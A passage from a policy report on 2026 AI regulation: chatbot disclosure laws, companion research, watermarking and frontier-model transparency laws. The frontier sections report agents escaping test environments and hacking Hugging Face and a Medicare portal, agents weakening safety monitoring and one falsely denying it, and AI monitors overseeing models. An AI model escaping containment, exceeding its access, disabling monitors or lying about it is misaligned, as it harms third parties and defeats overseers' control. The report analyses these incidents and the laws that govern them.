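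The legal risk is a better objection. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish figures that plaintiffs can use against them and offers no protection, so it favors employers that never run an audit. Connecticut will let courts consider an employer's efforts to test for bias when judging a discrimination claim. Goldfarb would similarly give credit to employers that commission independent audits and fix the problems they find. This would make honest disclosure less risky, although too much credit could excuse employers whose tools still discriminate.

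Trade secrets are a weaker objection to these laws. SB 951 requires companies to disclose only the type of technology, not a list of the jobs they plan to automate, which a competitor could learn from. Local Law 144 requires ratios but no account of how the software works. Uber and Ola also failed to persuade the Amsterdam court that trade secrets justified withholding what drivers needed to know.

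Causation is the hardest problem, because layoffs usually have several causes at once. Suppose the insurer loses a large client in the same quarter that it installs its software, and then dismisses 60 handlers. Management might attribute 35 of the job losses to the lost client and 25 to the software, but another manager could honestly reverse the numbers. SB 951 also does not specify whether 25 out of 60 is a "substantial part".

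New York could avoid much of this by asking every employer that files a layoff notice which tasks the departing workers did and whether software will do any of them within the next year. The insurer can answer that without deciding why it dismissed anyone, and its former employees can see whether the answer was true.

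## Rules that chatbots must say they are machines

New York lets employers decide privately whether they have to disclose their software. A rule that chatbots must identify themselves as machines leaves operators less to interpret, because they always know whether software is answering. The Pro-Human AI Declaration contains such a rule and another against exploiting children's attachment to chatbots. Chatbot rules took effect in California, the European Union and China in 2026. Much of the concern is about AI companions, which people use as friends, partners or confidants, though most of these users already know that they are talking to a machine.

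### What companions may do to people

On Character.AI, users talk to software that plays fictional characters, romantic partners, mentors or therapists. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, those who used the chatbots more intensively spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. The links were weak. One standard deviation more use went with 0.17 of a standard deviation less time with others, which accounted for a drop in well-being of only about 0.02. Because the researchers measured all three in that one survey, some people may have turned to the chatbot after they had already lost company.

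Other evidence is more reassuring. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes a controlled study in which chatbot use had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. Four weeks later, word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. A review, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, treats dependence as documented for some groups of users but not yet measured across a population, so companions probably harm some people, but the number is unknown.

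The design of some companions makes the worry more plausible. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that claimed to need them and pushed them to engage more. When one user's parents opposed her going to a concert, her companion told her they might not understand how much it meant to her. A friend might have said the same, but without working for a company that profits from longer conversations. Chatbots can also harm users' judgment. *Technological folie à deux* argues that a chatbot that agrees too readily can feed delusions in someone who is isolated or already has trouble testing beliefs against reality. These harms have no employer in a position to notice them, as one might notice a doctor losing skill.

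### Four sets of rules

| Law | In effect from | Main duties | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | January 1, 2026 (yearly reports from July 1, 2027) | Notice to users who could be misled, a suicide protocol, reminders for known minors | Injured people, in court |
| California's AB 489 | January 1, 2026 | No false suggestion of a health care license | Licensing boards |
| Article 50 of the EU's AI Act | August 2, 2026 (December 2, 2026, for marking the output of older systems) | Telling people they are dealing with AI, marking AI-made content, labeling deepfakes | Public authorities, with fines |
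| China's Interim Measures | July 15, 2026 | Safety assessments and limits on how human-like services behave | Internet regulators |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service or office work. But starting in 2027, another California law will require large businesses to disclose their chatbots, according to Focal News' *California's 2027 Law Blitz* (2026).

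An operator must tell adults that a companion is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. Article 50 similarly makes an exception where it is obvious that the user is dealing with an AI. An operator whose app advertises "AI friends" can therefore argue that it owes adults no notice.

The operator has extra duties to minors. It must always tell them that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual images. These duties apply only to users the operator knows are minors, so a company that never asks about age has fewer duties. New York's earlier companion law avoids this problem by requiring reminders every three hours for all users.

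SB 243 also forbids operators to run a companion chatbot without a protocol to keep it from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line, and operators must publish its details. From July 2027 operators must report how many referrals they made, but not what happened to the users afterwards. A high number could mean that many users are in distress or that the software flags harmless messages, such as sad song lyrics.

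### What the right to sue is worth

Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. California's legislators deleted a comparable right to sue from the No Robo Bosses Act, so dismissed employees lack this remedy.

The amount depends on what a court counts as one violation. Suppose a 15-year-old talks to a companion chatbot for seven hours every Saturday and Sunday for a year, and the operator, which knows the user's age, never sends a reminder. It has omitted two reminders on each of 104 days, or 208 in total. The claim is worth $208,000 if each omission is a violation, but $1,000 if the whole failure counts as one.

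The family must also show that the violation caused the injury. That may be possible if the operator had no suicide protocol, but it is much harder if the violation was a missing reminder, because the operator's lawyers can cite research suggesting that the reminder would have changed little.

### Chatbots with a doctor's title

California's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) bans any term in an AI product's advertising or operation that implies that a licensed human is providing the care or advice. It also lets licensing boards enforce the existing rules on protected titles against whoever develops or deploys the AI. Calling a chatbot an "AI psychologist" might break the law even if nobody thinks it is human, because the state reserves the title "psychologist" for license holders.

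AB 489 imposes one of the easier duties in the field to check, because an inspector can search advertisements and transcripts for forbidden words. Each use counts as a separate violation, and a board can ask a court for an injunction. However, the law gives patients no right to sue. It also regulates credentials rather than advice, so a chatbot that never claims to be a doctor can still recommend a dangerous dose in a doctor's confident tone.

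### Europe and China

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems but kept most of Article 50 on schedule. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes that the article applies regardless of a system's risk class. It covers chatbots, synthetic content, emotion recognition and deepfakes, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The EU delayed only the requirement for machine-readable marks on AI-made content. Systems already on the market before August 2, 2026, had until December 2 to comply, while newer ones had to comply at once, Net Influencer reports. Violating Article 50 carries the same maximum fines as violating the high-risk rules, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

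China relies more on checks before release. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other departments adopted the country's measures on human-like AI services on April 10, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that a provider must assess a service's safety and report to the provincial regulator before launch, and again when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Providers are also liable if they break the rules, according to Duball in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*.

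A Chinese regulator can raise a problem before anyone uses a companion chatbot, whereas a Californian court has to wait until an injured user brings a case. But Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026) reports that China's measures also aim to protect national security, and a state that reviews companions for safety could use the same review to control what they discuss.

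### Whether a label changes anything

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested the central idea of Article 50 on 1,500 British adults in the week before the article took effect. Each participant rated a policy on a 100-point scale, chatted with a bot that argued for it, and rated it again. The bot was instructed to persuade people with facts and to hide that goal. One group saw no label, a second saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the same notice plus the bot's instructions.

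| What participants saw | Average shift towards the bot's position |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the bot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made practically no difference because, even without one, at least 98 percent of people knew that they had talked to an AI. People did notice the label, since 98 percent remembered it.

Revealing the bot's instructions halved the effect. The experiment did not test the parts of that disclosure separately, so most of the reduction may have come from the admission that the bot was supposed to hide its aim. Participants also had to stay for at least two exchanges, while real voters could leave sooner. Still, the result suggests a better disclosure rule for companion chatbots too. Operators could be required to reveal any instruction to prolong conversations or discourage goodbyes. Regulators would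 need access to the real instructions, because a company could otherwise publish a harmless version.

A label has more effect when it corrects a false belief. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 492 German students exchanged answers to a series of questions with a partner for about 15 minutes. The partner's answers came from either people or a language model, and the researchers sometimes lied about which. When students believed their partner was human, the model's answers to personal questions created more closeness than people's answers did, 4.48 against 3.85 on a scale of nine pictures. This seems to be because the model's invented characters revealed more about themselves.

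Participants who believed they were talking to an AI felt less close to their partner (3.72) than those who believed it was human (4.17). But those who knowingly talked to the AI still felt about one point closer to it at the end than at the start. The experiment may understate how attached a lonely person becomes to a companion that remembers months of conversation, because the AI's answers came from PaLM 2, an older Google model, and the researchers excluded students with mental health problems.

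### Marks on pictures, sound and text

People often cannot tell who or what made the pictures and videos they scroll through, so a label can give them new information. Companies have three main ways to label content. They can put a visible notice on it, attach data about its origin to the file, or hide a watermark in it by slightly altering pixels, sounds or word choice.

Each kind is easy to lose. Somebody can crop out a notice. A screenshot copies the picture without the attached data, and many websites discard that data when they compress an upload. A watermark in the pixels usually survives a screenshot, but heavy editing may destroy it.

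A text watermark is a statistical pattern in word choice. For example, a company could secretly divide the vocabulary into two halves and make its model slightly prefer one of them. A person who writes 200 words will take about 100 from the favored half. A count of 130 is strong evidence of the watermark, because chance would produce a count that high fewer than once in 50,000 texts. But if a student rewords half of the text, the count falls to about 115, and chance produces a count that high about once in 50 texts. A teacher who treated 115 as proof would wrongly accuse about two of every hundred students who wrote their own work.

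California's AI Transparency Act took effect at the start of August 2026, alongside the EU's rules, and requires traceable data in AI-made images and audio, according to Maxwell's *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* (2026). It originally covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000, enacted on September 30 with immediate effect, removed that threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). Governor Newsom signed a ban on deleting digital watermarks the same day, his office announced. The ban may deter websites that routinely strip watermarks, but it will do little to stop anonymous forgers or people who run downloaded models with the watermark switched off. As honest companies mark more of their output, people may start to trust unmarked pictures more than they should.

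Exemptions also leave gaps. Usercentrics notes that Article 50 does not require a label on AI-assisted text that a person reviews before publication. As with the bank clerk's clicks, this raises the question of how much review is enough. In California, the advertising industry opposed a law on labeling AI-generated performers because it "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech", according to MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026). A short label costs an advertiser little, so the objection is stronger as a point about free speech than about cost.

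### Users who already know

In an opinion paper described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminders may backfire with people who confide in a companion chatbot every night. People often confide in a chatbot because it is not human and will not tease them or gossip, and confiding tends to deepen attachment. A reminder might also make an isolated person feel lonelier. At worst, they fear, it could encourage a suicidal user to think of dying as a way to join the chatbot, a wish that one young person expressed in a final message.

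Each step has some support. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) was sad to be talking to an AI because it felt as though she had nobody else. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) links confiding in companions to greater dependence. But Zhang and colleagues found that users who confided more at the start were not significantly more likely to use the chatbot for company a year later. Neither side can cite a trial of three-hourly reminders among lonely users, and Laestadius herself calls for research on when to send them and when to pause them. Until that research is done, a reminder in the middle of a conversation about suicide looks like a bad idea. The case for referring the user to a crisis line does not depend on the user being confused about whether the chatbot is a machine.

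Other measures try to change the companion or limit its use. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) proposes prompts that encourage users to share a worry with a friend, independent audits, and a cap on what a chatbot remembers between emotional conversations. The cap could weaken attachment, but the chatbot might also lose the record that a user mentioned suicide last week. An earlier version of SB 243 would have banned reward systems that foster addictive use and required outside audits, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The final law contains neither provision. On September 10, 2026, Newsom signed child-safety laws that include limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). A session limit works even on a teenager who knows the chatbot is a machine, but the teenager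 can switch to another app.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

General consumer law may cover more harms than rules requiring chatbots to say they are machines. On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents or friends.

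The states allege that OpenAI deceived customers about safety, so they do not need to show that anyone mistook ChatGPT for a person. A user who knows that ChatGPT is a machine can still believe a false assurance that it is safe. A state can also sue on behalf of the public, without a family having to prove that a missing notice caused a particular injury. But the state still has to prove that the company's claims were false or its practices unfair, and a court may take years to decide.

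OpenAI answers that it already has protections for children, including parental controls and break reminders. It says that users under 18 need a parent's permission, that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. These figures are relevant to how common the problem is but cannot rule out serious dependence in a minority. If one teenager in 50 spent five hours a day on ChatGPT and the rest spent nine minutes, the average would still be just under 15 minutes.

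OpenAI also wants policies that cover the whole industry and "not just one company". This is a fair point, since a judgment against OpenAI would not bind a small companion app with worse protections. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans and that a much larger group of 42 took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta. But a case against one company can affect its rivals. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state that included stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram, and it quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones.

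## Transparency duties on the developers of the strongest models

The most capable AI models can harm people who have never used them, sometimes before release. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California had required developers to report critical safety incidents since January, but *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the break-in did not meet the law's threshold. New York and the European Union have similar laws, and the events of 2026 are a good test of all three.

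### What developers must publish

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to companies that use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model. Its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish, and follow, a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish a report on its abilities, its intended uses and the results of their risk assessments, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. If a company uses a model only internally, it sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the model's catastrophic risks, according to the California Legislature.

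SB 53 doesn't set a safety standard, so a company can write a weak framework and comply by following it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this approach as a way to collect evidence before legislators commit to rules that may soon be outdated. Companies design the precautions because they have most of the expertise, and the government checks their claims.

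Published promises also give outsiders something to check. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with a new model, which OpenAI disputed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). In September the group said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Such accusations are much harder to make against a company that has promised nothing. But only the attorney general can seek a penalty under SB 53.

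New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amendments in March 2026. The amendments bring the act closer to SB 53 by defining large developers by revenue instead of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But New York kept a shorter deadline than SB 53's for reporting incidents. It also gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write rules, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That office could clarify a vague term without waiting for the legislature.

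The EU's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and are separate from the high-risk duties that it postponed. Every provider must publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Most of the safety information goes to the European Commission, not the public. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, describes the duties in more detail.

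| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | EU rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025 (fines from August 2, 2026) |
| Safety framework | Public | Public | Goes to the Commission under the code |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", which the code turns into 2 to 15 days |
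| Who receives the report | California's Office of Emergency Services | The new state office | The Commission and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Which incidents count

SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

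- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

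Late amendments narrowed the bill by limiting some categories to incidents that cause harm, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. Some summaries still describe the earlier, broader version. ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm's guide, includes behavior that "materially risks" death, injury or loss of control, which would cover far more than the statute does.

The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, but it fell short of the threshold, probably because nobody died or suffered bodily injury. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should not have vetoed his stricter SB 1047 in 2024. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a model's unrequested behavior demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, and the hack would probably have qualified. New York's 72-hour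 deadline may not help much, because the amended RAISE Act borrows key definitions from California.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53. In August, after the hack, it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

Two cases that OpenAI described in October come closer to SB 53's wording. Agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so, ABC News reported that month. This might count as deceiving the developer to get around controls. But OpenAI would also have to conclude that the behavior showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it said the behavior might only be "benign" over-persistence. The developer is the first to judge that risk, much as New York's employers decide whether their hiring software needs an audit. Incident reports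 are also exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI filed one.

### Who learned what in 2026

| Who | What they learned | When | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face | July, days after the attack | Hugging Face told OpenAI |
| The public | The same attack | July 21 | OpenAI announced it, though SB 53's incident rule did not require a report |
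| Australia's government | An OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June | September | No frontier AI law obliged OpenAI to tell a foreign victim |
| The public | 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most from May or June | By October 16 | OpenAI published a list under its own policy |
| California's attorney general | More than 80 losses of control during testing | By November 16 | The state investigated and issued a subpoena |

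The Australian case exposes a gap in reporting deadlines. They normally start when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its agents poorly gets more time to report. California alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escaping agents for weeks before the Hugging Face attack. A 72-hour deadline would not have started until OpenAI noticed.

The other gap is that these laws require developers to report to their regulators but not to the victim. If OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach to California in June, the report would have been confidential, and SB 53 would not have required anyone to pass it on to Australia. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Ordinary data-breach laws don't fill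 this gap, because they require the organization that holds the data to give notice, and it may not know that anyone got in. A shorter reporting deadline in California would have helped Australia less than a rule requiring developers to promptly notify any organization whose systems their agents enter without permission.

The 19 published cases and the 80 losses of control may be based on different definitions, so the difference does not prove that OpenAI hid 61 incidents. But Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that the larger number came out only after the attorney general opened an investigation in September and served the subpoena around the start of October. A coalition of 15 states also demanded answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding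 Transparency From OpenAI*.

### Employees who want to report a danger

A developer's staff often know about an incident before any regulator does. Under SB 53, developers may not stop covered employees from reporting a serious danger to the public or a breach of the act, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible. The final text covers employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

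Suppose a data-center technician sees traffic from a test that is supposed to be offline. The technician is not a safety employee, and a contractor would not be an employee. California's general whistleblower law may still protect employees who report what they reasonably believe is illegal. Meeting that standard could be difficult here, because the Hugging Face hack apparently did not have to be reported. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees must rely on New York's general labor law. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

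### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53.

Both laws are much older than AI, and neither has a threshold of 50 deaths. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state argues that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, but removed safeguards during testing and failed to follow its own policies. Like the eight states that sued over ChatGPT, California can win this claim by proving that the company's assurances were misleading. A public nuisance is a condition that unreasonably interferes with a right the public shares. California cities and counties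 have used this law against makers of lead paint. The alleged nuisance in this case is the danger that OpenAI's experiments pose to anyone with a computer connected to the internet. In its complaint, the state calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that he also seeks repayment of people's and organizations' losses, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. Eighty losses of control would come to $200,000 per defendant, but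 a million users who each read a misleading safety claim could mean $2.5 billion. The order to change practices probably matters more, because a judge can supervise it and punish disobedience.

OpenAI answers that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It says it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. The complaint that four nonprofits filed against five developers on November 12 gives this defense some support. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reports that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. But similar problems at other companies do not make OpenAI's assurances true. The nonprofits want a court to block further development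 of the most advanced models. Unlike Bonta, they must show that they lost money or property, because the law requires this of private plaintiffs.

### The European Commission's plans

The Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly in December 2026, according to a December 4 Bloomberg report cited by Reuters. Both companies had disclosed that agents left their test environments and hacked other systems. Since August the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale in the EU and impose fines.

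The companies may have a strong defense because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. The Next Web reported in October, in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, that some lawyers think this exemption covers the tests. The Council of Europe's treaty has a similar gap. The Commission could reply that an escape in testing is evidence of how well a company manages risks from the related models it already sells in Europe. That argument is plausible if the tested model is closely related to a released one, but weaker if it is experimental, with different training and fewer safeguards. If the exemption holds, Europe's rules will apply only after the stage at which the worst incidents of 2026 occurred.

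### An outside check on Anthropic

A company's report on its own risks is more credible if somebody independent has reviewed it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on October 20, 2026. Anthropic had claimed that as of July 2026 the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing goals it did not intend (misalignment) was low.

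METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Reassurance based on the models' limited capability weakens as they improve. Between July and November, the score of Anthropic's best public model on the Remote Labor Index more than doubled.

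The public version of the risk report also left out examples that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Companies have good reasons to withhold some details, because a list of weaknesses in a monitoring system could help people evade it. SB 53 lets developers redact their publications to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A reviewer who sees the full report can still tell the public, as METR did, whether the missing details make the risks look greater or smaller.

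None of this was compulsory. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but it does not require them to use any.

### Stopping a model in 35 seconds

The Pro-Human AI Declaration calls for an off-switch that works "promptly". In OpenAI's own research, a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The company also says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access.

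A fast halt is useful only if someone knows when to order it. The Hugging Face attack lasted about 60 hours, and OpenAI learned of it from the victim. With the same monitoring, the new switch would not have shortened the attack. Detection is therefore the more important half of human control here, and much of it relies on AI. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) notes METR's testimony to Congress that many developers mainly use other AI systems to monitor the models they test. This reliance is worrying because two agents weakened OpenAI's monitoring. An outside inspector could test both detection and the halt by staging a harmless escape without warning and timing how long the company takes to notice and stop it. None of the three laws requires such a drill.

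### Agreed limits on capability

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree to limit how far their systems exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Unlike the Declaration's ban on superintelligence, the proposal would let development continue in steps.

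Such limits need a measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next. If a model gives two successive words probabilities of 1/8 and 1/2, the geometric average is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. Better models have lower perplexity. The measure takes little computation and, unlike an exam, has no top score that every good model soon reaches.

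Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thinks a perplexity limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. That training can make a model much better at running a long project without making it better at predicting the next word, so a company close to its limit could keep improving its agents and still comply.

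Kaplan's objections seem strong enough to rule out perplexity as the only measure, but they are not objections to limits in general. Companies could combine perplexity with tests of what agents can do, though they would then have more arguments about which tests to use. A harder problem is that the companies would be making the agreement without a government. Competitors who jointly hold back a product may violate antitrust law unless a government approves, and nobody could punish the first company that leaves the agreement.

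### What a $1 million penalty is worth

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's November article *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Over 92 days, that is about $185 million a day, or $128,000 a minute. The table shows how long a company with that revenue takes to bring in the amount of each maximum penalty.

| Penalty | Amount | Time to bring in that much revenue |
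|---|---|---|
| SB 53, per violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| SB 53 before the late amendments | $10 million | 78 minutes |
| Original RAISE Act, later violations | $30 million | 4 hours |
| EU, 3 percent of a year's turnover at this rate | About $2 billion | 11 days |

IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill* gives the original New York figures. Hochul negotiated them down, and the New York Law Journal (2025) called the resulting stakes "modest."

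Suppose the company can release a model a week earlier by skipping a risk assessment it has promised to publish, and the week's delay would cost it 1 percent of that week's revenue, or about $13 million. A $1 million penalty would not deter the company from skipping the assessment, even if the state were certain to find out. With a possible fine of $2 billion, skipping stops being worthwhile once the chance of paying the maximum exceeds about 0.6 percent.

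The European figure is less impressive for a company growing this fast, because the AI Act bases the maximum fine on turnover from the previous financial year. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. A year at that rate would give a maximum fine of about $168 million, and the chance of paying it would have to exceed about 8 percent.

Companies have reasons to comply beyond these sums. One careless release could produce several violations, and customers may leave a company that a regulator has publicly accused of hiding risks. A false safety report can also become evidence in a much larger consumer or investor lawsuit, where liability is not capped at $1 million. SB 53 may therefore deter companies more through the statements it requires than through its own penalty. This works only if companies make the statements, and one with something serious to hide may prefer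 to withhold them and pay the penalty.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The companies promised to maintain "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess them, and set up a board committee to study the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned a committee of about ten people to oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

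The accord goes further than California's SB 53 in one respect, by calling for an audit. But the company chooses the auditor, and the report goes to the company's own directors. The accord sets no deadline for telling a government about an incident and no penalty for ignoring the promises. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the event that the way to address the risks was "still under discussion". The accord also states that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

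The promises might still become enforceable indirectly, though a company can promise less to reduce its risk of a lawsuit. If a company falsely tells customers that independent auditors check its controls, a state attorney general can sue for deception, as Bonta has done over OpenAI's earlier assurances.

### Whether Congress will displace the state laws

The companies and the White House prefer one national rule to many state ones. Congress could achieve this through pre-emption, in which national law displaces state law, but it has so far refused. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that sought to weaken state AI laws through federal lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, as IAPP explains. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE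 Act a few days later.

Congress had not displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act by early December 2026. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) says this makes strong federal AI legislation much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. Democrats and Trump can therefore each block a bill they dislike, which favors the existing state laws for now.

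The case for a single rule is strongest when states regulate how developers build models, because a company cannot easily train a different model for each state. It is weaker for reporting, since a company that can report an incident in New York within 72 hours can send the same facts to California well within 15 days. Pre-emption would also weaken safeguards more if Congress put little in place of the state laws, because voluntary promises like the accord's would be the main safety commitments left at the national level.

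New York can spare developers some of the duplication and still penalize them for breaking the reporting rules. Its new office can approve a federal law or guidance document as an alternative standard for incident reports, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A developer that chooses the federal standard must send New York copies of its reports, and failing to meet that standard violates the RAISE Act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

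## Union contracts and works councils that limit AI

Courts cannot directly enforce the promises companies made in the White House accord. Union contracts also contain company promises, but the workers have their own lawyers and can strike. Hollywood's writers and actors have used contracts to limit AI since 2023, and dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts have used them to ban some automation. In Germany, works councils elected by employees have a legal say over software that can monitor them.

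### Why a contract can be easier to enforce

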